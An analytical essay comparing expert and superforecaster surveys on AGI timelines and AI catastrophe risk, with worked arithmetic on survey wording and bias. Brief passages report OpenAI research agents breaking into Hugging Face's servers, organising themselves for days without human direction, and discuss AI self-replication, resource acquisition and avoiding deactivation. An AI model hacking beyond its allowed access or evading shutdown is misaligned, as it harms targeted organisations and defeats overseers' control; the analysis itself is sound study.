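The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, also included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

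A reader could easily take this to mean that experts think AGI as likely as not by 2050. However, that date assumes AGI arrives this century. If one person had given all the median answers, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or 40%. It would reach 50% only around 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

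Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026 in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

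AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues similar questions since 2016. Its latest survey, from 2024, is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results for two definitions of human-level AI.

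| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that does the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every desk job at a limited cost | 50% by about 2057 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
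| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

Definitions explain part of the gap between Legg and the panel, because an AI could match a typical person and still do worse than a good tax lawyer, or cost ten times as much. They explain much less of the gap between Hassabis and the panel, because an AI that could derive general relativity could presumably do most desk jobs. The panel might still exclude such a system if it were too expensive or not for sale, but those conditions hardly explain a gap of nearly thirty years, so Hassabis and the panel also disagree about the speed of progress.

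Hassabis and Legg see unreleased models, which most panelists do not, but they also help run a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. The panel answered before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its short-term forecasts have sometimes underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that, soon after the survey closed, a model reached the score on a hard programming test that the median expert had expected in 2030.

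The panelists are moving slowly towards the laboratories' view. In LEAP, they place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now put the probability of level 10 at 11%.

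### Why the MIT panel gives higher figures

A group at MIT surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 areas of risk, the experts estimated the harm over the following five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments take practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks.

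MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Under business as usual, experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 18 of the 24 risk areas.

| Area of risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical steps |
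|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI with the wrong goals | 17% | 9% |

The difference between the columns is roughly how much the experts thought neglect would add to the risk. They thought that practical steps would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, a danger people usually associate with superintelligence. The estimate is imprecise because MIT described the steps in one sentence and each expert had to imagine the details.

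LEAP's answers can be put on nearly the same time scale. Its experts gave the smaller event a 25% chance of happening by 2031, on the assumption that it happens at all. Multiplying this by the 62% gives

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155,

or about 16%. If the 18 areas in the MIT study were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.90^18 ≈ 0.85.

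LEAP's panel seems to give a 16% chance to an event that kills 50 people, and the other panel an 85% chance to one that kills a million. LEAP's event should be easier to reach, because its death threshold is lower and the monetary threshold is the same.

Much of the 85% comes from assuming independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world handles AI badly, and that each area then has a 50% chance of catastrophe but otherwise has none. Each area still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 20%. The MIT researchers warn that catastrophes in different areas are probably correlated, and they never asked for a joint probability. Their areas also overlap. If AI helped somebody build a biological weapon, it could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the formula would count the same disaster twice.

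Even with dependence, the total is at least 22%, the largest single figure. That is still higher than LEAP's 16%, even though the outcome it refers to looks much worse.

Both surveys use a $100 billion threshold, but they apply it differently. LEAP asked about an event, while the MIT panel rated how severe the harm from each kind of risk would be over five years, and such harm can build up without any single disaster. For example, LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. If losses rise evenly between those years, they add up to about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who attributed 60% of this to AI could rate the harm as catastrophic on MIT's scale. MIT raised its financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already do more damage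 than that every year.

MIT's scale puts $100 billion in losses at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. LEAP's threshold implies $2 billion per death. An event would therefore most likely meet LEAP's threshold through deaths, but count as a catastrophe on MIT's scale through financial losses or harms that can't be quantified.

Intangible harms probably matter a great deal in some areas. Experts gave false or misleading information a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe, and few of them can have expected it to kill a million people in five years. A loss of democracy is easier to imagine, but LEAP's event excludes it and LEAP asked about it separately. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts see roughly a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Someone who counts that as a catastrophe will give a higher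 figure than someone who counts only deaths. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech has ten columns of harm, from property damage to privacy, and it is unclear which one each expert had in mind.

MIT's figures are also higher partly because they are means, while LEAP's are medians, and a few very worried people can raise a mean a long way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. If the typical MIT expert likewise gave 5% where the mean was 10%, the calculation that assumes independence would give 60% instead of 85%. The format may also raise MIT's figures, because an expert who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly over five levels would give catastrophe 20%, about what the two highest areas received.

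LEAP's 16% has its own flaw, because multiplying two medians does not necessarily give the median of the experts' own products. For example, three experts might give the event a 10%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and a 60%, 25% and 10% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050. The medians, 62% and 25%, multiply to 16%, but the experts' own products are 6%, 16% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

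### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Because experts disagree this much, a different panel could easily produce a different median.

MIT's panelists chose the areas they felt qualified to rate, so those who rated the danger of AI-made weapons were mostly people who think about such weapons. Some panelists had volunteered through a public form. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more extreme case, a forecasting survey in which many participants were junior AI professionals. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. In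 the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at certain venues, but only about 15% of the people it reached in 2023 replied. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That reduces the concern about bias by age or country, but it doesn't rule out that worried people were more likely to respond.

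Picking experts with less interest in AI safety would not remove the bias either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may make people worried, in which case a panel of safety specialists is better informed. It may also be that people who already worry are more likely to study the arguments, in which case the panel is just more worried to begin with. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, but surveying the same researchers before and after they read the arguments could.

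The MIT study also shows how much the rankings depend on what experts are asked to rate. Overreliance on AI, the area closest to a neglect forecast, ranked 20th of 24 by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three areas that concerned them most. They may have chosen it because it is familiar, or because it causes harm that a severity scale based on deaths and dollars leaves out.

### What the wording changes

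An early LEAP report, from 2025, originally described one of its survey questions in a way that could mislead readers. It stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The blogger titotal, who credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the mistake, explained why the two differ.

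Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that 85% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. The share this expert should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Conversely, an expert who answered 23% and had the same view of the panel would believe that rapid progress had less than a 5% chance. But many people probably answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

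A single forecast of catastrophe risk for the century depends on how likely rapid progress is. Leaving aside LEAP's middle scenario, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%, while a 5% chance gives 2.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording and defended the question. It argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can still check who forecast well by counting votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what others will say, and that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted this last point, but would have asked for both the plain probability and something the institute could score. Asking for both would have been better, since most readers wanted to know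 the plain probability.

Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose, and the options may have led people to predict faster progress.

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording in its surveys by giving random groups of researchers different versions of a question. For example, the median dates for the two definitions in the earlier table are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Researchers who named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years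 away.

Questions about extinction gave steadier results. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. One version added a limit of 100 years, and another asked only about cases in which people could not control the AI. The median for each version was 5% or 10%. But 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% in the version about losing control, compared with 47% in the general version. The difference could be chance, but researchers who thought carefully about both should have rated the general outcome at least as likely, because it includes the cases where people lose control. Grace has defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate it.

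All these versions asked for a percentage, which may be why they agree. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which the answer format changed the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of 750,000. When asked for a percentage, people gave a median of 5%. When asked for odds of 1 in some number, with the odds of other unlikely events as examples, they gave about 1 in 15 million. The participants were college graduates, not AI experts, and experts may have firmer views. But people who answer in percentages tend to pick round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, none of which fits a belief that the chance is 1 in 100,000. AI Impacts could test whether the format also affects experts' answers by asking half of its next sample for odds.

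In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave probabilities for extinction, but for misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality they mostly rated how much concern each deserved. More than half thought these deserved substantial or extreme concern. The answers show that the same people can take both kinds of danger seriously, but not which kind they think is more likely.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

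In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give such estimates no weight. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. They also argued that a democratic government owes the people burdened by a policy a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number nobody can explain is not such a justification.

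A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions helps less than it seems to, because rare events say so little about skill. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent disasters, and another gives 0.1%. If the first is right, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them happens:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

It would therefore take hundreds of similar cases to learn which forecaster to believe, and humanity can't go extinct more than once.

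Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that the large effects of question wording suggest even the average answers are not an accurate guide. They reply that every other method is noisy too, that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, and that decision-makers should combine several kinds of evidence. However, averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Errors that everybody shares, such as a preference for round percentages, remain, and the wording experiments suggest that these can be very large.

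LEAP partly answers the complaint about track records. Many of its questions will have definite answers within a few years, so the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and look at their other forecasts. This should work reasonably well for the event that kills 50 people. For extinction, it relies on the unproven assumption that skill at predicting test scores and hiring carries over to unprecedented events. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave extinction by AI this century a median probability of 0.38% and AI experts gave it 3%, and good records on other questions did not settle which group was right.

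A government that refuses to use a probability still has to make a judgement. If a ministry does nothing about a danger, it acts as if the danger were too small to matter, which is an unstated estimate.

MIT's study notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. But whether an area reaches 10% depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoff for catastrophe, and they admit that small changes to the scale could move some areas across that 10% threshold. That makes the figure a poor basis for an automatic rule, even if action is justified on other grounds.

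How much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose that better monitoring of power grids costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a fifth. It is worth the money if the disaster has more than a 5% chance, because

0.20 × 0.05 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

If the panels' 16% and 85% were both estimates of the chance of that disaster, the government should pay for the monitoring whichever figure it believed. Suppose, though, that a long halt to AI development is justified only if the chance of extinction is above 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% counts against the halt and the AI researchers' 5% supports it, but a different answer format might change either figure a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against using the survey figures to decide on the halt, and much weaker against using them to decide on the monitoring.

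## What forecasters found when they worked through their disagreement

A survey can show that two groups give very different probabilities without showing why. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people who disagreed about AI to debate their views over weeks or months. In 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* tried to list everything they agreed on.

### Four months of argument

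The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In four stages, they estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They made their own forecasts and worked in teams that wrote up the arguments on each side. The two groups began to exchange views with each other only after months of work.

The institute could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, because they would have to wait until then to be paid. For forecasts about years after 2030, it instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters give their own probability and also guess what the other participants will say, and the best guessers score highest. It also paid for persuasive explanations. These rewards gave people a reason to study the other side's thinking.

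Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
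| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figures for 2100 are about six and eight times the superforecasters'. Their figures for 2030 are 35 and 200 times as high, although both groups considered a disaster that soon very unlikely.

Four months of discussion hardly changed these views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes. It is less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the answer was too distant for them to be embarrassed by being wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This doesn't show bias by itself, because they may honestly believe that AI will become dangerous only later. But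 they also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which such a belief explains less well.

Participants offered more practical reasons in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought that written comment threads were inadequate for such complicated questions, and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

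People who were good at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the superforecasters' figure, though this group had only five members. Superforecasters outscored experts only at guessing what other superforecasters would say, perhaps because many of them know one another.

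Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

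Yet the groups mostly agreed about where to spend money. Given an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to reduce risks to humanity, both groups assigned AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more discussion, in a study described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study,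 recommended some of the concerned participants. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view.

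By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could state the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Their disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

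Participants then looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are pseudonyms).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
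|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The gap to expect once the answer is known is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about 5% less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues reach nearly the same percentage with a more complicated measure.

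The arithmetic makes it hard to get a figure much higher than this. If Blake had also given the finding 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible future estimates average out to her present one. By this measure, a question brings two people closer only if they disagree about its answer. The most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, so they had little near-term disagreement to reduce. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between another pair, who gave the METR finding probabilities of 1% and 55%.

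The two groups also trusted different people. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

Two of the questions already seem to have answers. One asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should count, since Anthropic's AI did much of the work. Based on the forecasters' answers in 2023, the result should hardly change either group's estimate of the danger. The concerned group's median estimate would be 20% after such a proof and 23.75% without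 one, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

The other question was whether a developer would disable one of its own expensive AI systems after the system sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI has deactivated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack was the reason and the model cost at least $10 million, the answer is yes. The concerned group had given a yes a 30% chance, and the sceptics had given it 5%. A yes would raise the concerned group's median to 30% but the sceptics' only to 0.20%, widening the gap between them to almost 30 points.

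The METR question remains open. Agents got into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, in July, but it shut them out within days, so the break-in doesn't show that agents can avoid deactivation.

All these conditional estimates are shaky. The concerned participants estimated how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. Their median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such disasters. Each group also had only 11 people, so one or two changes of mind can move a median a long way.

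### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the institute widened the question to cover the next thousand years and include outcomes that people might survive, such as AI halving the population or lowering average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
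| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Overall, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Some of this agreement may reflect guesswork, because nobody knows much about the year 2700 and people who have no idea often choose middling numbers. The difference in timing looks more reliable. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

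Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work. Several sceptics expected the remaining tasks to keep people important for a long time, or expected robots to lag behind software. The sceptics as a group gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

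These results bear only indirectly on forecasts of harm from neglect. The sceptics' median forecast for a large fall in human well-being by 2100 through the misuse of AI was 4%, and the concerned group's was 2%, so doubting extinction did not make people complacent about other harms. But misuse is not the same as neglect, and the survey had no separate category for harm from faults that people fail to notice or repair. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the study's focus on extinction confusing, because they broadly shared the concerned group's estimates for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction about five times less likely.

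### What the authors of two rival forecasts agree on

In July 2025, researchers at a workshop run by CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years of AI and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who took part, then drafted an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from *AI 2027*, and with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

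The essay uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All the authors broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over some, and progress in AI research to be limited by the parts AI hasn't taken over. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

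The forecasters disagree about what will limit AI progress. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think the main limit is AI's own ability, so they expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI requires long experience in the outside world, where systems serve real customers, fail and improve, and that laboratory work cannot replace this. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

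This difference also affects their views on safety. All five say that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that current AI should not run critical systems by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely largely on other controls around the AI. *AI 2027* argues that those controls work for weaker systems but will fail against superhuman ones, so alignment is essential.

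Both sides support a fairly long list of policies. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI too. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence. Current practice is still far from transparent, as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's study showed.

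### One year later

Many of the shared predictions are hard to get wrong because they are consistent with almost any outcome. The authors thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still failed at simple jobs such as booking a flight. The general picture has held up well so far. Models have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still falls short of a human professional on nearly six in ten projects.

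The more definite claims have proved less accurate. The authors wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and could not work alone for long periods. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves for days without human direction. The authors also expected AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is a large change in one year. Staff reported a much larger productivity gain, so something is still limiting progress, as both sides predicted.

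They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. *AI 2027* only just agreed, since its authors' medians at the time ranged from 2030 to 2035. After METR's findings, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Those at the upper end of that range no longer share the earlier view.

The boldest shared prediction was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me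 near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP three days later, solving a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

After the Riemann proof, the prediction holds only if "independently" means that no person sets the direction, and it still has more than two years to run. That reading is narrow, because a doctoral student who solved the same problem with a supervisor's guidance would certainly have made a discovery. Two companies' systems also settled VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on one gifted person's guidance.

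Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check every step of a proof without waiting for a clinical trial or a crop. The proofs are strong evidence against a low ceiling on AI reasoning, but almost no evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, about slow feedback from the outside world. A comparable run of discoveries in medicine or materials, with AI choosing the experiments, would be much more direct evidence against that claim.

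The essay ends by saying that its authors are working together on indicators to show early on which of the two futures is coming. Such an indicator is useful only if the two sides expect different results. If Kokotajlo gave some event an 80% chance of happening by 2028 and Narayanan gave it 20%, and it happened by then, that would favour Kokotajlo's view by four to one. One reader of the essay suggested asking what would follow if AI did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the creative ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor's open-world evaluations could supply some of the data for the indicators, if both sides stated in advance what scores they expect.

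### Where the burden of proof lies

Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance (odds of 1 to 999) and a worried forecaster gives it 25% (odds of 1 to 3). They then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic's odds become 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the worried forecaster's become 10 to 3, or about 77%. They agree about the evidence and both reason correctly, but the gap between them grows from 25 points to 76. To move from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if the danger is real.

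The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and no experiment provides it. Both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, in a world that usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it stranger to expect humans to go on living safely beside something smarter, since humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

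Neither comparison is very good. Humanity has survived this long without such machines, so its survival is little evidence of how it would fare with them. The comparison with mammals depends on AI competing with people for land and resources as one species competes with another, which the sceptics doubt.

One participant called the sceptics' starting point "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Lifland raised the same issue about Carlsmith's six steps when he asked whether to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe or those of the conditions for safety. Forecasters could do the calculation both ways to check how much their answers depend on this choice. If their probabilities of catastrophe and safety don't add up to 100%, they have found a mistake.

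Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast very far ahead. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Stopping there is reasonable if advanced AI comes slowly enough for people to see the next stage approaching. If it comes quickly, they leave out the part that matters, so their choice not to forecast the distant future depends on their forecast of how fast AI will advance in the near term.

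The accuracy of forecasts may help show whose starting assumptions deserve more trust, but not soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn from the questions that resolve in 2030 whether good medium-term forecasters hold different views on long-term risk.

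For some decisions, the burden of proof hardly matters. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Audits and whistleblower protection cause little enough disruption to be justified at either figure. A long halt to AI development would be more disruptive, and the two sides disagree about such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restrictions aimed at harms that have not happened yet, while Kokotajlo's team fears that by the time the harm is obvious, people will no longer be able to stop it.

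## How earlier forecasts of both kinds turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction or civilisational collapse, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted smaller things with nearer dates. They now have a fairly long record of predicting AI test scores. Few forecasts of harm can be checked, mostly because people who warn of harm seldom name a date or say how much harm would prove them right.

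### Test scores in the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the tournament where superforecasters and experts argued for four months. The Forecasting Research Institute then checked what probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
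| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. A better language model tends to do better on all four tests, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would give all four together a probability of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1.

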